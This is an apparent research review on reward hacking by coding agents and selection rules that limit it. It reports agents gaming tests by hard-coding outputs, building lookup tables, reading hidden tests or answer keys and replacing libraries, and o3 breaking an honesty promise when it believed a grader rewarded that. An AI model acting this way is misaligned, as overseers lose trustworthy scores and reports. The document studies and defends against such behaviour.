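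Measurements over many runs suggest that both kinds are common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares public scores, which the agents could see, with scores on realistic tasks, which they could not. The share of runs with reward hacking, meaning a rise in the public score with no gain on the realistic tasks, was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. So nearly half of the final share was present by step 10, and the rest came with further optimization. Some of the increase may be built into the measure, because a run cannot count as hacked until its public score has risen. The measure also counts ordinary overfitting together with tricks that look deliberate.

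*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared three selection rules for coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked individual features, and hidden tests checked those features in combination. One rule builds a tree of programs and expands the highest-scoring one, another follows a single chain of revisions and keeps the best program so far, and the third returns the last program in the chain. With Claude Code as the proposer, the visible pass rate exceeded the hidden one by roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three rules.

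Because the third rule never chooses between candidates by score, that result suggests that most of the gap comes from the agent alone, as it reads the test results and revises its program to pass. With other agents, the size of the gap did depend on the rule, but not in a consistent way. The keep-the-best chain had the largest gap with Codex, while the tree had the largest with OpenCode. More steps did not close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

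Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table of the test inputs, which is clearly reward hacking. But a database that handles joins and grouping separately and fails when a query uses both may just have a bug. Zhao and colleagues also found that weaker models have larger gaps, which we would expect if many of the failures were bugs.

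On a task where exploits are easier to recognize, the stronger model exploited the scorer more often. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had agents pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid packings score about 2.636. With gpt-5.2-codex and no check for exploits, the top score exceeded ten billion. With the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the same loop and scorer produced no impossible scores, and the check flagged none of its programs when it was turned on. The check flagged 7.8% of gpt-5.2-codex's programs, and 16.6% when its agents could also look up records of earlier attempts.

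Changing the proposer therefore removed the exploit in this experiment, with almost no loss in score. The smaller model's best valid packing scored 2.63598, against 2.63599 for the larger model's. Each condition had only two runs, and the gap would probably be wider on harder problems.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. In their own experiments, though, the runs without a check still found packings as good as those from the best run with one, once they removed scores above 3. This may be because they drew 30% of parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs and kept five partly separate populations. In the worked example above, only top scorers could become parents, so programs without the exploit died out.

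### Revising against a judge's comments

A generate-critique-revise loop can exploit a judge's errors even faster, because the judge's comments reveal what it rewards. Suppose an LLM judge overrates confident writing. In best-of-N, the proposer has to produce a confident draft by chance before the judge can select it. In a revision loop, if the judge comments that the conclusion should be firmer, the proposer can make it firmer in the next draft without any comparison between candidates.

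A model that judges its own candidates may also miss the errors it made in writing them. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that self-refinement amplifies a model's bias toward its own work. It also cites a study by Asadolahi and colleagues of agents that grade their own attempts and save the lessons. The agents overrated their failures, and the inflation compounded as they retrieved those lessons for later tasks.

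Asgari and colleagues designed a loop to limit the damage. Before the agent starts work, its own model writes a small set of judges from the public documentation, which then stay fixed. The judges examine both the resulting state of the database or app and the agent's account of what it did. If an attempt fails, the agent gets one more try, with feedback that describes the evidence but never mentions the judges or their criteria. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes where the first did not, or if it beats the first by a set margin.

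With GPT-5.5, the method scored higher than the plain agent on two tool-use benchmarks, without any correct answers to learn from. The second attempt was the only component whose removal lowered the score in all five repeats. A version that kept revising its judging criteria during use did no better than one that kept them fixed. So a model's judgments of its own work can improve real results over one revision, but two attempts are too few to tell whether its ratings would diverge from real quality over ten or a hundred.

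Asking the proposer to criticize its own progress is a less dependable safeguard. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a self-critique step triggered at random or by a sudden jump in the public score. This step cut reward hacking on kernel tasks by about 17 to 19 points in some cases, had no consistent effect on algorithm-design tasks, and made the problem worse in some settings.

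### Keeping exploits out of the archive

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, lists three risks and suggests remedies for each. If the search raises one easy component of a weighted score and neglects the others, the page suggests adjusting the weights. If the search breaks a constraint because the gain exceeds the penalty, the page suggests raising the penalty or declaring such solutions invalid. If the search finds inputs on which the scorer returns a falsely high number, the page suggests using fixed random seeds and testing the winners on held-out data.

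Google Cloud also advises users to check for specific tricks by rejecting programs that call risky functions such as eval, confirming that code outside the editable region is unchanged, and running each program twice to compare the outputs. A program that finishes in microseconds probably has a hard-coded answer. The scoring code should be in a separate file that the model cannot see.

Some of this advice conflicts. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit and soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a program that passes four of five tests gives the search more information than a bare failure. But partial credit also lets a loop build an exploit in stages, and the first document lists ignoring soft penalties as a risk. For programs that fail outright, the guide suggests a score of −10,000 or −100,000. This score has to replace the ordinary one,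 because subtracting 100,000 from a score of more than ten billion, as in the circle-packing runs, would make almost no difference.

Testing the winner on held-out data after the run can stop someone from using a bad program, but by then the loop may have spent most of its budget refining it. Ishibashi and colleagues have a second agent read each program before it can become a parent. This check uses tokens, so under the same token limit the larger model produced 338 programs with it and 452 without it. For the smaller model, which produced no detected exploits, the check only lowered the best score.

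*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a recent kernel-writing loop that runs its robustness check only on each new best kernel, to reduce the amount of checking. Every kernel must first pass the official correctness test on every workload before it joins the archive. Of the new bests checked for robustness, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. A fragile kernel that never becomes a run's best can remain in the archive. Admission to the archive also depends on the scorer's code working correctly. For a period, a fault in the scorer made it count an evaluation as correct even if it had run fewer workloads than it should.

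A loop can also select on scores hidden from the candidates. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each version works on its tasks guided by a public score. The outer loop then grades that version on private data and keeps it only if it beats the best so far. In eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

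The rate of reward hacking on kernel-writing tasks, which had played no part in the selection, fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%. Repeated selection can therefore make a proposer less likely to exploit its scorer. A plausible reason is that gaming the public score does not raise the private score used for selection, so the code of such agents is not carried forward. But the agents also became more capable over the run, and may have cheated less because they could solve more of the tasks. Running the same loop with selection on the public score would help separate the two explanations.

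## The proposer: when training has already optimized it for the score

An evolutionary loop changes what a model writes by changing its prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it affects every later draft, even if the agent writes only one. A proposer trained this way may have learned to exploit the training scorer, which researchers usually call a grader, before the agent does any selecting.

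In the earlier examples, the exploit appears in 1 of every 1,000 drafts and always gets the top score. The proposer isn't optimized for the score and writes the exploit only by chance, so best-of-N needs 693 drafts to have an even chance of submitting it. Training might instead raise the exploit's frequency to one draft in three. The table shows how often each agent would submit the exploit.

| Candidates | Exploit in 1 of 1,000 drafts | Exploit in 1 of 3 drafts |
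|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 100% |

The trained proposer can do harm without any selection. With the indifferent proposer, an agent would have to choose the best of about 405 drafts to submit the exploit a third of the time, a KL divergence of about 5 nats by the best-of-N formula. Training that reached the same rate by changing only the exploit's frequency would move the output distribution by about 1.7 nats. Measuring KL divergence from the trained proposer leaves out even those 1.7 nats.

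We apply the replacement test to the trained proposer with four candidates. Choosing one of the four at random, instead of the top-scoring one, lowers the exploit rate from 80% to 33%. A corrected scorer that ranks exploits last lowers it to 1.2%, because an exploit is then selected only if all four candidates contain it. Keeping the faulty scorer but going back to the indifferent proposer lowers it to 0.4%.

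The corrected scorer does well here because the drafts vary independently. Suppose instead that the proposer always exploits a third of the tasks and never exploits the rest. The exploit rate is then 33% however many candidates it proposes, and a better scorer can help only by rejecting every candidate.

The effect of correcting the scorer also depends on what the proposer has learned. One model might have learned to write a particular exploit, which no longer raises the score after the correction. Another might have learned to produce whatever the scorer rewards, and if it has any information about the corrected scorer, it may look for a different exploit. In that case, changing the scorer also changes the candidates, even in best-of-N, where the proposer never receives a rating.

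### Exploits in a single attempt

It is realistic for a proposer to exploit the scorer in about one run out of three. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a more recent METR evaluation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Both are rates per run, so they do not depend on anyone picking the best of several runs.

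In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for exploitable scorers in 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for terminal agents. In more than 40,000 attempts, they told models to look for ways to pass a task's tests without doing the work. Further attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 confirmed 331 exploitable tasks and produced 3,632 successful exploits. Zhong and colleagues count 323 exploitable tasks in the same data, about 16% of the total.

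About 62% of the exploits passed the tests without implementing any real logic, and 29% made up the expected output. In 15%, the agent read the test code or an answer key, and in 12% it replaced system programs or libraries. These categories overlap.

The 16% figure describes the scorers more than the proposers. A task counts as exploitable if any attempt found an exploit, and the initial search averaged more than 20 attempts per task, so the figure resembles a pool success rate for cheating. The models were also told to cheat, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would look for an exploit without that instruction.

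The three models can be roughly compared as proposers because they faced nearly the same tasks, with the same tests and instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the tests in 69% of its attempts and solved the task properly in 2%. The figures were 61% and 9% for GPT-5.4, and 45% and 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus may have been more reluctant to cheat, or it may have found the honest solution easier. Either way, the choice of proposer made a large difference. This was not so in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the proposer's size mattered little and neither model had been trained against a scorer.

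Other benchmarks measure whether a model takes an exploit when nobody has asked it to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses multi-step tasks that have an honest solution but also contain shortcuts. It contrasts this design with ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by exploiting them. A model might cheat only when it has no honest way to pass, so the two benchmarks can produce different results for the same model.

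*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two known shortcuts (a hidden solution and readable tests) in 89 terminal tasks. Because every model faces the same shortcuts, differences in how often models take them come from the models. However, the benchmark detects only the exploits its designers planted.

Detecting exploits is difficult, and it is the main subject of *EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld. The benchmark gives agents programming problems in environments they can alter, and compares three ways of catching exploits: held-out tests, LLM judges and a record of which files the agent edited. Most capability benchmarks have no such checks, so an agent that exploits the scorer gets a higher score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* makes this point about one set of long software tasks.

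### Patching the scorer

Zhong and colleagues also used cheating agents to repair scorers. Their method is a loop with three LLM agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the tests without solving the task, with up to three attempts per round.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer rewrites the tests to reject the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the new tests only if the solver passes them.

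The loop stops when the hacker fails all its attempts in a round or the budget runs out. Fixers working on different tasks can share patches, which helps when many tasks use the same testing code.

One experiment used KernelBench, the benchmark in which Lange and colleagues had found flawed tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the patched scorer with 133 attacks in which a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed published exploits. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the original scorer and never against the patched one. When attackers got no hints, patching the scorer reduced the success rate from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

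This comparison changes only the scorer, because the researchers collected the attacks once and ran the same submissions against every version. For the same reason, it does not show what the attackers would have tried against the patched version. The patched scorer stopped every attack in the test set, but it probably still had errors, since the loop's own hacker, which could read the scorer's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

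A weaker search for exploits made the scorer look more robust than it was. In one variant of the loop, the hacker could not read the scorer's code and the fixers shared no patches. This variant rated the scorer robust after two rounds, but Gemini's hinted attacks still succeeded 52% of the time. Opus's unhinted attacks succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any patching.

Patches can also make a scorer reject honest work. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers checked patches against a fixed reference solution instead of an LLM solver. The patches ended up blocking a standard way of loading custom kernels that the reference solution did not use, so the final scorer rejected every honest submission. The researchers then showed the fixer honest attempts that had failed and had it relax the overly strict checks. This brought the acceptance rate back to 98% for Gemini and 92%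 for Opus without letting any of the exploits through.

Patching helped less on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests. The success rate fell from 39% to 17% for unhinted attacks and from 50% to 39% for published exploits. The acceptance rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. Rewriting the tests cannot repair some tasks. For example, a task may require the agent to overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

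In the Terminal-Bench results, repeated attempts also added less than independent attempts would have. If each of three unhinted attacks on a task had succeeded independently 39% of the time, at least one would have worked on about 78% of the tasks, but the actual figure was 56%. After patching, the expected figure under independence was 42% and the actual figure was 30%. Exploits were concentrated in certain tasks, so extra draws would raise the exploit rate more slowly than the table at the start of this section suggests. On the tasks where exploits are concentrated, extra draws would also give a corrected scorer fewer honest alternatives than independent draws would.

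### How training spreads an exploit

Training, like reranking, draws many attempts and favours the ones with high scores, but with far more attempts. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand attempts would occur about a thousand times in a training run of a million.

Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds that an attempt contains the exploit. If the exploit starts in one attempt in a thousand, it appears in more than one in three after nine rounds; if it starts in one in a million, this takes 19 rounds. An exploit a thousand times rarer therefore needs only about twice as much training, provided the model produces it often enough for the grader to reward it.

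*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies an attempt's probability, and let z be 1 if the attempt has some trait and 0 if it does not. The new frequency of the trait is the average of w·z over the old attempts, and w averages 1 because probabilities must still add up to 1. In its simplest form, the equation is therefore

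change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z).

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait does not cause the reward. In one experiment, the reward for a small artificial policy depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Training made a trait positively correlated with that quality more common and a negatively correlated trait rarer, although the reward function ignored both. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, because its covariance with anything is zero.

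The covariance also shows why penalizing detected exploits can fail. Even if a monitor catches most exploits, the ones it misses still earn a high reward and keep becoming more common. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) instead confines what the model learns from detected exploits to a designated set of parameters, which are deleted after training. This prevented reward hacking, including exploits that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiment directly tests changing the proposer, although so far only with small models and simple monitors.

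A general tendency to work out what the grader rewards is more worrying than an exploit that works on one task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

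Suppose a run has 1,000 training updates spread evenly over 10 environments. Only 100 of them can reinforce a trick that works in just one environment, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy of working out what the grader wants. With 100 environments, only 10 updates can reinforce the trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the general strategy.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if the model starts out less likely to reason about reward, such reasoning still comes to dominate if the variety of training increases enough. On a log-log plot of initial likelihood against training variety, the boundary between where this reasoning dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. For real training runs, this is still a hypothesis.

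If the prediction is right, it undermines a common remedy. When a model learns the wrong lesson from its training tasks, developers usually add tasks on which that lesson fails. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly predicts the grader's preferences will also do well on the new tasks, so training on them won't penalize it.

### Whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes a model that has only learned habits that happen to score well. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart by ordinary testing because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

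To separate them, the researchers change a model's beliefs about the grader. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite; the other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the behaviour changes to match the grader's supposed preference, the size of the change measures how far the model follows that preference over the leadership's.

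Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model might recognize the statement as a test. The documents also have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the final method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

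They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

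The late version broke the promise about as often before it was given any documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behaviour. Some of the fall to 9% may have come from the amount of text about honesty, since both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version. That cannot explain the 78-point gap between the two copies, because both were given text about honesty.

The trend also appeared on 14 coding evaluations that measured harmless preferences, such as using single or double quotation marks. The models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between users, leadership and the law changed little. But the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and it was barely visible on simpler measures. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it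 in 39–42%.

Training a model to exploit tests had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 points on average, and a version with this training shifted by 86. Learning to exploit tests may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

The course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method used on o3 to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo may have received too little of this training, or may have a weaker grasp of what a grader is, but neither explanation has been tested. The o3 result is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though the Olmo result suggests that it doesn't always do so.

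### Selection and control

Reranking and the behaviour of a trained agent are both called "optimization", but Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that they are different things. A selection process, such as best-of-N, generates many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. Trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters.

A control process gets only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its course using sensor readings and cannot go back to try another route. Each decision affects both the result and the options that remain.

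A terminal agent making a single attempt on a real computer is a controller in this sense, while the reinforcement learning that produced it works largely by selection. Demski notes that people often design controllers through search, and that controllers can also contain a search. A chess program considers many moves before it makes one, and a reasoning model may similarly consider several approaches, including an exploit, before it acts on one. An agent with N = 1 may therefore still do a good deal of selection, because N counts only finished attempts.

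Demski's distinction also explains why optimization pressure is harder to measure in a trained agent. In a selection process, we can compare the chosen option with a random one from the same pool. A controller has no such pool, so we have to decide what it would have done without optimization, and Demski thinks there is no clearly right way to do this.

Selection also leaves more evidence. If a reranked pool contains both an exploit and a legitimate solution, someone can compare them. With a single attempt, a reviewer has only the record of what the agent did, which may be hard to interpret. When Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge complete records, including the agents' reasoning, it caught 82% of exploits with a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught 44% after they removed the agents' reasoning and comments.

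Demski does not treat the distinction between selection and control as sharp, and suggests that it may separate two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. For example, a game-playing program is a selection process when it compares moves and a controller when viewed over the whole game.

### Aiming at a grader or at a value

Some alignment researchers think the most dangerous proposer is one whose goal is a high rating. Alex Turner has argued this about a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor tries to find the plan with the highest rating. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor is then optimizing for a high estimate rather than for diamonds, so it has an incentive to find any plan that would make the grader vastly overestimate the number.

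Turner thinks no realistic grader could withstand this. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the grader would have to avoid overrating any of them. Even people who spent thousands of years studying each plan would be vulnerable, because some plans would manipulate them.

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. It can also misjudge a plan, but it has a reason to avoid such mistakes, because they would leave it with fewer diamonds. It also doesn't need to compare every possible plan. Turner reports considering at most three plans in most planning sessions, with most of the work going into generating them. On this view, safety depends mainly on the proposer and little on the final selection.

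Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this only moves the problem. A capable agent's plans have to be strongly selected for something, whether by a grader, by training or by the agent's own values, and if that target is slightly wrong, the plans will be bad. An agent that tries to get a high score from a grader may trick it. An agent trained to value diamonds may have been rewarded by mistake for making pictures of diamonds, and will then pursue pictures. Shah adds that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself protect against this, because we still have to ask what process generated them.

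Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. An agent can care somewhat less about diamonds in some situations without doing anything disastrous, and it does not search for flaws in its own values the way an actor searches for flaws in a grader. Shah agreed but said that graders do not have to be perfect either. They only have to be robust enough that the agent cannot exploit their errors. Shah's main worry about values was that training might instil the wrong one, which the agent would then pursue with all its ability.

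Charles Foster, another commenter, distinguished how an agent's motivation works from how developers give it that motivation. Developers could fail to give the agent the right motivation with either design, by instilling the wrong value or building the wrong grader. But Foster argued that an actor aimed at a grader has a further problem, because it searches for the grader's errors. Shah replied that the size of the problems matters more than their number, and that a grader also has an advantage, since developers don't have to decide in advance everything the agent should value.

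The evidence supports Turner's claim that aiming at a grader is a distinct danger. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, against its developers' stated wishes. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would not have responded so strongly to that belief. The KernelBench experiment also fits the claim, since a hacker with access to the scorer's code was still finding exploits after 14 rounds of repairs.

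Turner also expected that developers would not end up with agents of this kind, and the o3 result counts against that. Ordinary training on scores moved o3 toward maximizing a grader's output, though nobody built it for that purpose. However, Højmark and colleagues measured only a tendency to side with the grader, which is much weaker than searching all possible plans for the one that fools it best.

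Shah's broader claim also has support, because a good deal of harm occurs without any attempt to target the grader. Stroebl and colleagues found that the wrong programs passing weak tests had ordinary bugs. In the trait experiments, a trait spread only because it correlated with reward. The hacker-fixer results also partly support Shah's view of graders. On KernelBench, patches made with a weaker model stopped every recorded attack by two stronger ones, so a scorer that still has errors can be good enough for a particular set of attacks. The patched scorer was not good enough on Terminal-Bench, where 17% of unhinted attacks still succeeded.

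None of these experiments compares the two designs directly. That would require two equally capable proposers, one that follows its grader and one that reliably holds good values, and nobody has shown how to produce the second. But the o3 result bears on which part to repair. If a proposer follows its grader, changing what the grader rewards, or what the model believes it rewards, can change the proposer's behaviour a great deal, as the fall from 87% to 9% shows. The improvement lasts only as long as the model expects a grader to reward honesty. If a proposer has learned a bad habit or a wrong value, a better scorer may reject its work, but the proposer will keep producing the same kind of work until someone changes the model.

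## Selection rules that press less hard on the score

Changing the selection rule is usually easier than retraining a proposer or repairing a scorer. Several research groups have proposed rules that favour high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one. Running such a rule on the same candidates and scores shows how much of the harm comes from the original selection rule.

### Choosing with a softmax

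*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), where λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose a coding agent has four patches with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top-scoring patch hard-codes the answers to the visible tests and leaves the bug in place, so its true value is 0. The second fixes the bug (true value 2), the third fixes part of it (1), and the last breaks another feature (−4). At λ = 1, the weights are e³ = 20.1, e² = 7.4, e = 2.7 and 1, which add up to 31.2. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

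| λ | Hard-coded | Correct | Partial | Harmful | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| Best-of-4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A moderate λ works best here because the score is right for the worst patch and wrong only for the top-scoring one. The rule still picks the top-scoring patch most often, so if that patch also switched off the password check and were worth −10, the expected value at λ = 1 would be −6.0, compared with −2.75 for a random choice.

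With λ fixed, increasing the number of draws, N, brings the output distribution closer to a "tilted" distribution, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(λ·score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 2025 paper proves that the remaining gap, measured in KL divergence and relative reward, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Optimization pressure therefore levels off as N grows, unlike in best-of-N.

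The level it reaches depends on the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, suppose the scorer gives the exploit a 10. With many draws, a softmax over the raw scores picks the exploit about 10% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 89% of the time at λ = 1. In the circle-packing runs, where an exploit scored above ten billion, the same softmax would have given almost no protection.

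Khalaf and colleagues first convert scores to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, which removes this problem. At λ = 30, the rule then picks the exploit about 3% of the time, however many candidates the agent draws. Best-of-30 also picks it 3% of the time, and the two rules select from each part of the ranking at almost the same rate. A softmax over the ranks of 1,000 candidates therefore gives roughly the same result as best-of-30 but uses more compute.

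### Finding the right amount of pressure

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one parameter, μ, instead of two. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many candidates and returns the highest-scoring. The chance that the winner's rank is below u is u·e^(μ(u−1)), so its density is

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)).

Best-of-Poisson is an efficient substitute for the tilted distribution, which has the highest expected score possible for its KL divergence. When the two have the same expected score, Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution. But it is no gentler than best-of-N. With an average of 100 draws, it submits the exploit in our example 9.5% of the time, the same as best-of-100.

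HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses the parameter for any of these rules. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the setting at which the expected true score stops rising. For best-of-N, with Q(u) again the average true value at rank u, the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.

Soft best-of-N works best at the pressure where true score and rank have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Below that point, a little more pressure shifts the choice toward better candidates, and above it, toward worse ones. If we use scores instead of ranks in the four-patch example, the covariance reaches zero near λ = 0.95.

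HedgeTune assumes that the true score changes direction at most once. If it changes direction twice, as in the earlier counterexample, HedgeTune could settle on the lower peak.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. From about 50 draws onward, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ had an expected true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N with the same number of draws. The comparison tuned the selection pressure only for the soft rule, so best-of-N might achieve some of the same gain with fewer draws.

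They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which supplied the true scores. Tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true score and avoided the later decline. When a proxy always conflicted with the true score, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

### Weighting candidates in a straight line

InferenceTimePessimism, the rule that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces the exponential weights with linear ones. It has a parameter β, where a larger β means weaker selection, and works as follows:

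1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff c such that the weights max(0, (score − c)/β) average 1 over the candidates.
3. Go through the candidates in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one extra draw.

If the four patches above are the only ones the proposer might write and β = 1, the cutoff is 2/3. The rule then picks the hard-coded patch 58% of the time, the correct one 33%, the partial one 8% and the harmful one never. The expected true value is 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the best softmax. Linear weights do better here because they can exclude the harmful patch without concentrating so heavily on the hard-coded one.

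They also limit how much likelier selection can make any output, to roughly the largest possible reward divided by β. Under the tilted distribution that limit can grow exponentially in the same ratio. With C for the coverage coefficient and ε² for the scorer's mean squared error, as before, Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

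This bound does not depend on N, so drawing more candidates cannot raise the regret above it. Performance can still fall as N grows if the regret starts out below the bound. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the best β, each term is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-N at its best N. This requires about 300 samples instead of 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The table shows results on GSM8K, with Mistral 7B as the proposer and up to 8,192 candidates per question. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

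| Scorer | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the weakest scorer, replacing best-of-N with the gentler rule raised the result by 16 points, turning a loss into a small gain. Keeping best-of-N and replacing OASST with ARMO-RM raised it by 76 points. With ARMO-RM, the gentler rule reduced the gain by about 10 points.

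The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They find that the two rules perform similarly when N is well chosen. They attribute this to answers being graded only as right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect a larger difference when graders also assess the proofs, but did not test this.

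### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Regularized best-of-N, proposed by Sriraman and Block, draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score (rounded up), and returns one of those at random, without using weights. With N = 1,000 and M = 30, it picks from the top 34.

In the worked example, best-of-1,000 submits the exploit 63% of the time and has an expected true value of −5.5. If we keep the same proposer and scorer but use this rule to choose from the top 34, the agent submits the exploit about 3% of the time and the expected true value rises to about 1.2. Best-of-30 is almost as good, at 1.1, and needs far fewer draws.

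Sriraman and Block prove that the rule's shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: their coverage term at M, M times the scorer's pairwise error, and 1/N. As in InferenceTimePessimism, one parameter sets the pressure and another sets the amount of sampling. They also prove that for any factor, however large, there is a problem on which InferenceTimePessimism's shortfall is that many times larger than their rule's, even with the best settings for both. Their results are purely theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern.

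Their rule is in effect a sampled version of an older proposal from AI safety, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q under some base distribution. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, suggests using the actions a human would be likely to take as the base. In our terms, the base distribution is the proposer, and q is 1/M.

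A quantilizer guarantees a limit on expected harm because picking from the top fraction q makes each action in it 1/q times as likely as before and rules out every other action. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the proposer's. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm as the proposer on average, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

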